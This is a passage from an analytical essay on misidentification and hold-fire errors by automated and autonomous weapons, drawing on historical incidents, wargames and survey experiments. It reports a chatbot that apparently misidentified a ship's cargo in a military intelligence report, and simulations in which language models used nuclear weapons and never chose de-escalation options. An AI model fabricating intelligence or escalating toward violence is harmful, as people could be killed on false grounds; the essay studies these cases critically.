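The two incidents look like a clear example of the compensation argument, in which a missed attack leads the owner to fire too readily next time. The best evidence is Admiral William Crowe's endorsement of Fogarty's report. Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the military had revised the rules of engagement after the *Stark* to clarify that commanders could act on signs of hostile intent and did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The navy had also disciplined the *Stark*'s captain and the officer in charge of its control room, and both left the service, so any captain in the Gulf could see the consequences of waiting too long.

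But Sharp had found that the old rules already allowed a ship to fire first in self-defence. The revision may have changed how captains felt about doing so, which is much harder to document than a change in the rules.

Another American frigate, the *Sides*, was nearby and tracking the same airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, served under the same rules and also knew what had happened to the *Stark*, but he judged that the aircraft was not a threat. So knowing about the *Stark* did not make firing inevitable, though Carlson's ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading toward it.

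The crew's misreading also makes it harder to attribute the shooting to a lower firing threshold. Suppose the attack on the *Stark* had lowered American captains' threshold from 0.5 to 0.13, the value worked out earlier for a weapon protecting a ship. A captain who believed a fighter was diving at him might put the probability of an attack at 0.9, and he would fire under either threshold. The change would have affected Rogers's decision only if he put the probability between 0.13 and 0.5. The attack on the *Stark* could also have contributed indirectly, because men who have trained for a year to avoid a similar attack may be more likely to see a descending fighter on a screen that shows a climbing airliner.

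The attack on the *Stark* therefore probably made the American fleet readier to fire, but the evidence that it caused this shot is weak. A better test would compare how often American ships warned aircraft, locked on to them and fired at them before and after May 1987. One pair of incidents cannot provide that comparison, especially since American and Iranian forces had fought a day-long naval battle in April 1988 and intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas.

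### The *Hanit* and the fear of hitting one's own side

The *Stark*'s mistake happened again in July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A missile launched from the shore hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit*, which was enforcing a blockade off Beirut, and killed four sailors. The ship had interceptor missiles and a Phalanx. According to Israeli press accounts of the navy's inquiry, these defences were not active because the navy did not believe Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, and an officer had switched some systems off without telling the captain.

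Some accounts also cite the risk that a defence on automatic would fire at one of the many Israeli aircraft flying missions along the coast. If they are right, the crew accepted a greater chance of missing an attack to reduce the chance of a wrongful shot. That would have been reasonable if Hezbollah had no such missiles, but the estimated chance of a missile attack was too low. An intelligence officer had reportedly warned that Hezbollah might have the missiles, but the warning did not change the ship's readiness.

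Israel moved its ships further from the coast and went on fighting until a ceasefire in August. Israel was already bombing Lebanon, so the *Hanit* incident provides almost no evidence about whether a missed attack can start a war.

The best-known hold-fire errors involving automatic defences are those of the *Stark* and the *Hanit*. In both cases, people had decided beforehand that they didn't need the automatic defence, so no machine assessed the attacker and held fire. These incidents support the claim that missed attacks can kill many sailors. They are poor evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would misclassify an attack, and they could support leaving automatic defences switched on.

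### The Patriots in 2003

The American Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the opposite problem. According to the Defense Science Board's figures, real missiles were rare among the aircraft overhead, so false alarms were likely. The two cases differed in how the alarm led to a shot.

On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were too broad, and the Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on reacting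 quickly to missiles rather than on spotting false alarms, and they accepted the system's classification and fired.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution. She had not ordered anyone to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, which allowed a ready launcher to fire at a missile threat at once, and it did. Of the historical cases here, this comes closest to an autonomous weapon firing on a target it has misidentified, although a person took the last step before the launch without realising it was the last.

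Between those two shootings, an American F-16 pilot found a Patriot radar locked on to him, mistook it for an Iraqi one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. His reaction shows how one system's false alarm can provoke an attack within seconds, even between friendly forces.

Britain and the United States investigated and remained allies. A rival that had lost two airmen to the same fault might not have believed the explanation. The Patriot incidents therefore show how misidentification happens under largely automatic operation, but not how an adversary would respond to it.

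### Two shots from Iran

Two cases involve Iranian forces during a real crisis with the United States. On 20 June 2019 the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force, shot down an American Global Hawk, a large, unarmed surveillance drone worth well over $100 million. Iran published a position for the drone inside Iranian airspace, while the United States published one over international waters.

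President Trump approved strikes on Iranian sites and then cancelled them. He said he had stopped them ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which would not have been "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said a pilot aboard would have made a big difference. This fits the argument that the loss of a machine creates less pressure for revenge. An Iranian commander claimed that his forces had made a similar distinction by sparing a nearby American patrol plane with 35 people aboard.

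Trump also suggested that the shot had been the mistake of someone "loose and stupid", although Iran had publicly and proudly claimed it. Leaders who want to avoid escalation may be able to call an attack an accident even if the other side does not.

The incident is still only partly reassuring. The American government prepared to bomb another country over a lost drone, and the president said he called off the strike because of a casualty estimate that reached him late. The United States still responded with new sanctions and, according to officials who spoke to reporters, a cyberattack on Iranian military computers. Whether Iran made an error depends on what it wanted. If it meant to show that it would defend its airspace, and correctly judged that the United States would not strike, shooting down the drone served its purpose. People chose the target and gave the order, so the incident is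 not an example of a targeting error by an autonomous weapon.

The second Iranian case was plainly a mistake. On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences were expecting an American counterattack, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq over the killing of Soleimani. A Tor, a mobile short-range missile system, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died.

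Iran's civil aviation authority said in its 2021 final report that the crew had moved the Tor missile system and failed to realign it properly, leaving its north reference off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and, according to the report, fired without the permission he needed. The same year, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. It held Iran's authorities responsible for leaving civilian traffic in the air and thought their explanation left important questions unanswered.

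A better target-recognition system would have helped only if it used evidence unaffected by the faulty alignment, such as the airliner's transponder. A fully autonomous Tor with the same fault could have made the same mistake, without needing the permission that the human operator failed to obtain. But software might have detected that every airliner that morning appeared to be flying in the wrong direction.

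Iran denied responsibility for three days and blamed a technical fault in the aircraft. Videos, wreckage and foreign intelligence made the denial untenable, and on 11 January Iran admitted to a human error. Protests followed in Iranian cities. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which had all lost citizens or residents, did not respond with force. They pursued compensation and eventually took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

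This incident is weaker evidence than it seems about whether mistaken shots escalate. The victims' governments were not in a military confrontation with Iran and had no obvious way of attacking it. The United States was in a confrontation with Iran and could attack it, but had lost nothing in the shooting. If the same battery had destroyed an American transport aircraft with 176 soldiers aboard, the crisis might have gone differently. Iran's denial does show that a government may not be able to hide a shot near a large city for long, though a drone that disappears over the sea would leave far less evidence.

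### People who caught a false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983, is the usual example of a person who stopped a machine's mistake. His computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that Petrov decided not to report an attack to his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He was right, and the case shows that background knowledge can be a good reason to distrust a sensor. But he could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war.

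In a much more recent case, people also caught the error, but later and after other people had made it worse. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

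The error began with an analyst at a special operations command. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises the CNN story, the information about the ship's manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which readers trusted as they would any other.

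Four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military planes were in the air, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Officials called off the operation just before it began, after they looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report. One source called the analyst's report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

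No official has publicly confirmed or denied the story. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. A later letter from two House Democrats, which seeks a White House briefing by 11 November, also relies on public reports (FedScoop, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). All of this coverage goes back to the same anonymous sources, so the number of articles does not strengthen the evidence. The interception plans are reasonably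 well supported, but the claim about a near-war is one person's opinion.

That opinion is open to doubt. In 1993 American intelligence reported that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but nobody fired. The comparison is limited because China had agreed to the search, and an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous. Still, the incident shows that intelligence about a Chinese ship can be false without a chatbot being involved.

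Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an air force intelligence officer, made a similar point to Keating. She said bad intelligence officers hid the uncertainty in their sources long before AI, but AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Keating says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the mistake.

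The base rate is another reason to doubt such a report. If 1 cargo in 10,000 contained nuclear components, a tool with the error rates used earlier would raise roughly 100 false alarms for every real one. The analyst may have had good grounds to suspect this ship, which would make the alarm more likely to be real, but a reader of the finished report could not tell whether the analyst suspected the ship before seeing the chatbot's answer or because of it.

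The chatbot gave advice, an analyst passed it on in a trusted format, and commanders acted on it, but no autonomous weapon was about to fire. Preparing to board a ship takes hours, which left time for the late check. If the aircraft over the islands received similar false information, there would be only seconds to check it.

Automated systems' advice can also cause harm in war, when there are many targets and little time. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike carried out by people hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause and that the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted command system, remains in question. If outdated data was to blame, it could also have misled a human planner using a paper map, though such a planner perhaps could not have handled 1,000 targets in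 a day.

### A drone that chose its own target, and three lost jets

The clearest recent report of software selecting what to attack comes from Ukraine, where a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, attributes the account to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

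On that account, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and its onboard software chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks (Digital Trends, *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*). Ukrainian officials said the code showed which types of object the system had learned to recognise. An expert cited by the Times called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

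It is harder to say which error occurred. The drone blew up near the tanks without reaching them, so its software may have recognised the intended target before a failure of flight or guidance caused the deaths. Russian operators had also chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Legal responsibility aside, that decision endangered civilians before the software selected a target. Most of the evidence comes from one side of the war, although wreckage and code are better evidence than an official's word. Since Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, the attack cannot show whether an autonomous shot would turn a crisis into a war. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, and its former defence minister told the Times that those tests had killed no civilians.

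Kuwaiti air defences also mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters in the Iran war, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking, according to AP's *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had targeted one of the planes, but Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and the American command thanked Kuwait for its help.

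Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes the American statement, which does not identify the weapon or indicate whether a person approved each shot. The cause was still under investigation when the statement appeared, so it would be wrong to count these losses as failures of an autonomous weapon. Three losses in one incident suggest a shared cause rather than three unrelated mistakes, but either a faulty identification code or one confused crew could produce that pattern.

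### Comparing the cases

| Incident | Who or what decided | Error | Deaths | What the states did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Crew left an automatic gun on standby | Hold-fire error | 37 | Iraq apologised and paid compensation; no American retaliation |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Captain, misled by his crew's reading of correct data | Misidentification shot | 290 | Iran sued; the United States paid families |
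| Petrov, 1983 | Officer rejected a computer's false alarm | None | 0 | No military response |
| Patriots, 2003 | Crew accepted one false classification; automatic mode fired on another | Two misidentification shots | 3 | Allies investigated |
| *Hanit*, 2006 | Crew left defences inactive | Hold-fire error | 4 | A war already under way continued |
| Global Hawk, 2019 | Iranian forces, deliberately | Disputed, perhaps none | 0 | American strikes cancelled; sanctions and a reported cyberattack |
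| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator of a misaligned missile system | Misidentification shot | 176 | Iran denied it, then admitted it; lawsuits |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Misidentification, by the official account | 0 | Kuwait acknowledged the mistake |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Analyst relied on a chatbot; officials stopped the operation | No shot | 0 | Members of Congress sought answers |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Operators chose the place; software chose the object | Unclear | 3 | A war already under way continued |

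Few of these incidents involved full autonomy. Only the Zaporizhzhia drone clearly selected its own target, and only in the second Patriot shooting did a machine fire when its crew had not meant it to. In the other cases, people used machines, ignored them or never switched them on. Those cases can help predict how crews will supervise an autonomous weapon, but they are much less useful for predicting what it would do alone.

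Wrongful shots are also easier to find than failures to fire. A shot at an airliner leaves bodies, wreckage and an inquiry. When a crew correctly lets an airliner pass, there is usually no public record, but calculating an error rate requires counting those encounters too. If one navy fires wrongly once in 200 encounters and another once in 20,000, the first is 100 times as error-prone, but a list of incidents will show one wrongful shot for each.

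Missed attacks that do no harm disappear from the record in the same way. Suppose a defence fails to notice ten attacks, but eight of the attackers turn back or fire missiles that malfunction. Only the other two attacks count as hold-fire errors here, and only those two will be recorded, although all ten exposed a weakness in the defence. An incident list therefore understates how often defences miss attacks. It also understates the value of restraint, because it leaves out every tense encounter that ended quietly when somebody held fire. Autonomous weapons could reduce this problem by recording every contact, if militaries kept the records and let anyone compare them.

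The absence of war also does not show how dangerous these errors are. Four of the incidents involved fire between states that were neither allies nor openly at war with each other: the *Stark*, the *Vincennes*, the Global Hawk and flight 752. None led to a war, but these are famous cases that people chose to study, not a fair sample. Even a fair sample of four incidents without a war would rule out only a risk of war above about 53% per incident, at 95% confidence.

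Each case also has its own explanation. Iraq apologised to a government that didn't want to fight it. Iran was exhausted in 1988 and faced a much stronger opponent. Trump had lost a drone with no one aboard, and Canada and Ukraine had no practical military response to Iran. In all four cases leaders had hours or days to decide what to do. An autonomous weapon that fires by mistake does not take away that time unless the other side's weapons also respond automatically.

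## What do wargames and experiments show?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with these incidents, which are unusually comparable because they involved the same two countries only weeks apart. But the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey that autumn, and Russia may have been less willing to tolerate a second loss. An experiment can remove this doubt by giving two groups the same story with one detail changed.

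### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, ranging from enlisted personnel to a colonel, and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played the staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional crisis. Katunia, which was in a territorial dispute with the American ally Dakastan, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

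None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, shows of force and fighter escorts for later flights. One of them concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could escalate the crisis.

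Seven teams is a very small sample. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. At 95% confidence, the true share of drone teams that would strike could be as high as 53%, and the share of crewed teams as low as 37%.

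Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar story to 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. In the wargames, every team that lost a crewed aircraft also lost its crew. To separate the two losses, the survey varied whether the pilot died, was captured or escaped. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. They seem to have treated an attack on a person as more serious than an attack on a machine, whether or not it killed anyone.

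These results apply to both targeting errors. If the autonomous aircraft over the islands wrongly shoots down a camera drone, the drone's owner is in the same position as the drone teams. If the aircraft holds fire and the rival destroys another uncrewed machine beside it, the aircraft's own government is in that position. In the firing rule, the escalation cost E should therefore be lower in the first case, and M, the cost of a missed attack, should be lower in the second. The experiments don't show which falls further. Their scenarios also attributed the shot to Katunian forces rather than faulty software, so they can't show whether a government that lost a drone would accept a malfunction as an excuse.

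The drone teams' restraint had limits. Three of the four worried about looking weak, and one threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones. A software fault that destroyed five drones in a week might therefore be more dangerous than five separate faults over several years.

### Why do other analysts expect drones to be escalatory?

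In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones when they expected a mild response. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, makes this moral hazard central to its case that uncrewed systems are destabilising, arguing that commanders take more risks when no one on their own side will die as a result.

The article draws the idea from the researcher Jonathan Panter and cites a report by CNA, an American research organisation, which also predicts that automated systems will be escalatory. It describes CNA's analysis as largely conceptual and Panter's findings as inconclusive, and tries to supply the missing evidence with cases.

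In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and then bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel responded by attacking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russia eventually helped to end the exchange. The Forge plausibly argues that Iran would hardly have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's defences. But the strikes around Damascus followed the loss of a crewed jet, as Lin-Greenberg's results would predict. The comparison is imperfect, because his drone teams had lost an unarmed aircraft over friendly territory, while Israel was responding to an armed intruder.

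In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on its sensors. Panter thinks Russian commanders probably expected no severe response because no American life was at risk. The United States did not retaliate with force. The lack of a crew may therefore have made the confrontation more likely and the response milder, so both sides of the debate can cite the incident.

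The article is less convincing on machine error. It attributes the misidentification of Iran Air Flight 655 to the Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes*, but Fogarty's investigation traced the mistake to the crew.

Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts much of the moral hazard argument, arguing in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to widen. The remaining disagreement, as with Leys's similar claim about autonomous weapons, is mostly about whether total escalation rises or falls. Suppose military strikes follow 80% of shootdowns of crewed aircraft and 20% of shootdowns of drones. Replacing crewed patrols with drones then increases the number of strikes only if it makes shootdowns more than four times as common. If strikes follow 40% of drone shootdowns, the threshold falls to twice as common. The seven wargames are too few to establish either percentage,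 and all of them began after the shootdown, so no team had to decide whether to send the patrol.

The two sides also count different things as escalation. The Forge counts the destruction of a rival's drone, while Lin-Greenberg measures what the drone's owner does next. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his view that drone operations "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A drone incident adds violence if the alternative was no incident, but shows restraint if the alternative was shooting at a pilot.

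Neither side's evidence is about autonomous weapons. Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, carried no weapons and were the targets of the attack. Having no crew aboard should matter in the same way when software flies the aircraft, but an armed autonomous aircraft can also kill someone else's crew. The three teams that lost a crewed MC-12 are the relevant ones for that case, and all of them wanted to strike back.

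### A nuclear threat that nobody can call off

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other he has switched on a system that will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence confirm the order in both versions.

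Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would launch if NATO crossed Putin's line, and the chance that it would launch by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should join its allies in crossing the line. The first sample, 800 members of the public in 2023, read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second, about 1,060 in 2024, did not see that sentence. Each member of the public saw one version of the threat, and 117 members of Parliament saw both in random order.

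| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first sample | Public, second sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Estimated chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |

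In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9% when Putin controlled it. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, so even the automated threat was far from decisive.

The first two rows of the table show respondents' beliefs about two opposite errors. From Russia's point of view, the threat fails if NATO crosses the line and Russia does nothing, and it misfires if Russia launches when NATO has not crossed. Automation raised the first sample's estimates of a launch by similar amounts whether or not NATO had crossed, roughly as a lower firing threshold would. These respondents apparently expected the machine to launch more readily but to be no better at telling when it should.

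Automating the launch can make Putin's threat both persuasive and dangerous. If NATO intervenes despite the threat, Putin has a strong reason not to launch, because NATO could destroy Russia in return. NATO knows this and may doubt him. An automated system would launch anyway, so NATO has more reason to stay out. But if NATO misjudges the threat or decides that Estonia is worth the risk, nobody in Moscow can stop the launch.

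An invented example illustrates how the two effects combine. With Putin in control, NATO crosses the line 45% of the time and he launches in 40% of those cases, so the overall chance of a launch is 18%. With an automated system, NATO crosses only 36% of the time, but the system launches 90% of the time when NATO crosses and 2% of the time when it does not, so the overall chance is about 34%. Russia deters NATO more often, but a nuclear launch is nearly twice as likely. To leave the overall risk unchanged, automation would have to reduce the chance of crossing to about 18%.

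The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they became less willing to cross the line although they did not think a launch any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an automated threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for backing down. MPs who saw both versions may instead have noticed what the researchers were comparing and adjusted their answers, but Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found little sign of this in similar experiments.

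An earlier version of the study also included a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that after reading it, the MPs put the chance of a launch at 34.3%. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised that estimate by 4.2 points, to 38.5%, and automation added only another 0.6 points.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a commentary published in August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a state might use an automated launch system to shield an invasion, whereas the Soviet Union built Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation. Their warning is reasonable, but they overstate the results. They report that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Both statements are true of the first public sample, but the second sample was not significantly more willing to back down, and the MPs did not find the automated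 threat more credible.

We can learn little from the experiment about a patrol drone with two missiles. A single wrong launch in the Estonian scenario could destroy a city, so respondents had a strong reason to avoid even a small risk. An autonomous aircraft that will certainly shoot back threatens a much smaller loss, and a rival might decide to test it.

### Does it matter what a rival knows about your machines?

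Simply learning that a rival uses a lot of AI may change very little. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023 in which researchers randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The variation had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which was generally to combine several instruments of power.

The CSIS result may still be consistent with the Estonian one. The CSIS players were uncertain about a rival's general capabilities, while the British respondents read about a particular machine that was already switched on and would launch under stated conditions. Wargames also seldom have enough teams to detect a moderate effect, so the simulations could have missed one. They provide no evidence about either targeting error, because a rival's level of AI does not determine whether its weapons fire too readily or too late.

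*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation report, is more useful for framing the problem than for measuring it. One finding, which DefenceTalk republished, is that deterrence used to depend mainly on people understanding other people and will now involve additional pathways. Over the islands, for example, the drone's operator might turn away as a deliberate signal of restraint. A fighter pilot might recognise the signal, but the autonomous aircraft's software would process it as a change of course. If that change resembles the start of an attack run, the signal could cause a firing error. If the software always treats turning away as harmless, an attacker could exploit the rule and cause a hold-fire error. Wong and colleagues recommend wargaming more scenarios and evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems, which they treat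 as not yet established.

The experiments closest to hold-fire errors concern cyberattacks. In 2023, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published a study of wargames they had run with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups could exploit a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's nuclear command system. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of the results, many of these groups exploited it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of them launched a nuclear attack.

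A state that can disable its opponent's command system has reason to hope that the opponent's weapons will not respond, so in the deterrence calculation the exploit raises q, the chance that the defender holds fire. The result gives some support to the worry that a known blind spot tempts an attacker. However, roughly four in five or more of the groups that had the exploit did not launch a nuclear attack. The weakness was also much more serious than a gap in one patrol's defences, and a nuclear attack is much more serious than a raid on a few aircraft, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a rival would exploit a drone's blind spot.

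### How much do people trust automated warnings?

In the Estonian study, MPs thought an automated launch system was barely more likely than Putin to launch by mistake, whereas the public thought it was much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have had more faith in the testing a military would do before activating such a system. If ministers share that faith, they may be more willing than voters to deploy one. Neither group had seen the system's test results, so their answers show what they assume about automation rather than how well they judge it.

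A supervisor's trust matters a great deal when real attacks are rare. In the earlier crisis example, the system flags an average of 0.95 attacks and 9.99 harmless contacts for every 1,000 contacts it detects. Suppose a sceptical supervisor rejects 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real attacks. The weapon will then fire at about one harmless contact and 0.86 attackers. If a trusting supervisor rejects only 20% of the false alarms and 2% of the real attacks, the weapon will fire at about eight harmless contacts and 0.93 attackers. The sceptical supervisor prevents about seven more wrongful shots but lets through about 0.08 more attacks, so scepticism is the better policy unless a missed attack is more than about 90 times as harmful as a wrongful shot.

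These rejection rates are invented, and an experiment on supervision would need to measure both. Horowitz describes automation-bias research that examined both kinds of failure. People with a reliable aid missed events and also followed bad advice, but they were monitoring a simulated system, not deciding whether to kill anyone.

The Forge argues that undetected errors matter more than the overall error rate, citing the 1972 crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which killed 101 people. The crew were so occupied with a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice the aircraft slowly descending on autopilot. The article also cites the journalist Yuval Abraham for error rates as high as 10% in some advanced military systems, with supervisors failing to catch many of the mistakes. A single error rate does not separate wrongful flags from missed targets, so a commander could not use it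 to choose a firing threshold.

Too little trust is also dangerous. Horowitz describes "trust gaps", periods when a system works better than its users believe. A supervisor who underestimates the system will reject warnings that deserve action, which leads to hold-fire errors. Repeated false alarms can reduce trust, as they did for the sailor on the *Stark* who silenced his missile alarm.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

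Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set large language models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. The Daily Perspective's *AI Models Chose Nuclear Strikes in 95% of Simulated War Games* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight de-escalation options, which included surrender. The news site Common Dreams quotes Payne as saying that almost all the games involved battlefield nuclear weapons and three quarters reached threats to use strategic ones.

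In Payne's games, language models read about a crisis and selected a national policy. The software on a patrol aircraft has a different task: it must work out from radar and camera data whether an approaching object is attacking. The games therefore don't show how often a weapon would shoot at a harmless drone or miss an armed one.

The games still suggest that offering a machine a peaceful option does not ensure that it will ever take it, since the models had ways to back down and did not use them. The designers of an autonomous weapon face a simpler version of this problem. If they reward the software for stopping attacks and do not penalize escalation, nothing in its objective favors letting a lawful target go. The games also give commanders reason to be wary of asking a language model whether to loosen a patrol's firing rules.

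Other simulations produced more restraint. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that nuclear use tended to occur when a side was about to lose a regional war and was usually limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. Battlefield nuclear weapons also appeared more often than threats of all-out attack in Payne's games, so models distinguished between levels of nuclear use in both sets of simulations. The two sets differed in how readily models began using nuclear weapons, which could be due to the scenario, the available moves or the instructions.

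Training may also affect how often a model escalates. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that all five language models tested in an earlier simulation escalated in some way. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback about its answers. A single model is weak evidence, since it probably differed from the others in other ways. But if training does affect escalation, results for one generation of models may not apply to the next, and developers have already released successors to the three that Payne used.

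The models' choices also don't predict what leaders would do. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* evaluated an AI system that played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The system put coherent and realistic pressure on the attachés but was poor at representing leaders' psychology and the volatile, personal way Russia makes decisions in a crisis. In past incidents, restraint often depended on such personal factors, as when Trump cancelled a strike on Iran at the last moment.

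The War on the Rocks article *When the world's at stake* calls for more scientific wargaming, in which researchers calibrate their AI players and run controlled games many times. For example, the same model could play the same crisis with and without a deadline, or with the peaceful options listed first. Until someone does this, it will be hard to tell whether a model escalated because of its training or because of the game.

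### What would an experiment on both errors look like?

None of these studies varies both targeting errors in one design. Lin-Greenberg varied what a shot destroyed, and Schwartz and Horowitz varied who controlled a launch. Schneider and colleagues studied a weakness that might stop an opponent from responding, but did not compare it with a weapon that fired at something harmless.

A direct comparison could use the encounter over the islands. Researchers would write four versions of the story, varying whether the drone is attacking or harmless and whether the autonomous aircraft fires or holds fire. Some respondents would advise the aircraft's government and others the drone's, making eight groups, and all would choose from the same list of responses. To distinguish between 40% and 50% support for a military strike with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group would need about 390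 people, or roughly 3,100 in total. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public but not that many serving officers or MPs, so each officer or MP would have to read several versions.

The versions would also need comparable losses. If the missed attack killed a pilot and the wrongful shot destroyed only a camera drone, the experiment would mostly repeat Lin-Greenberg's finding about crews. Researchers could have each error kill one person, then rerun the experiment with only machines lost.

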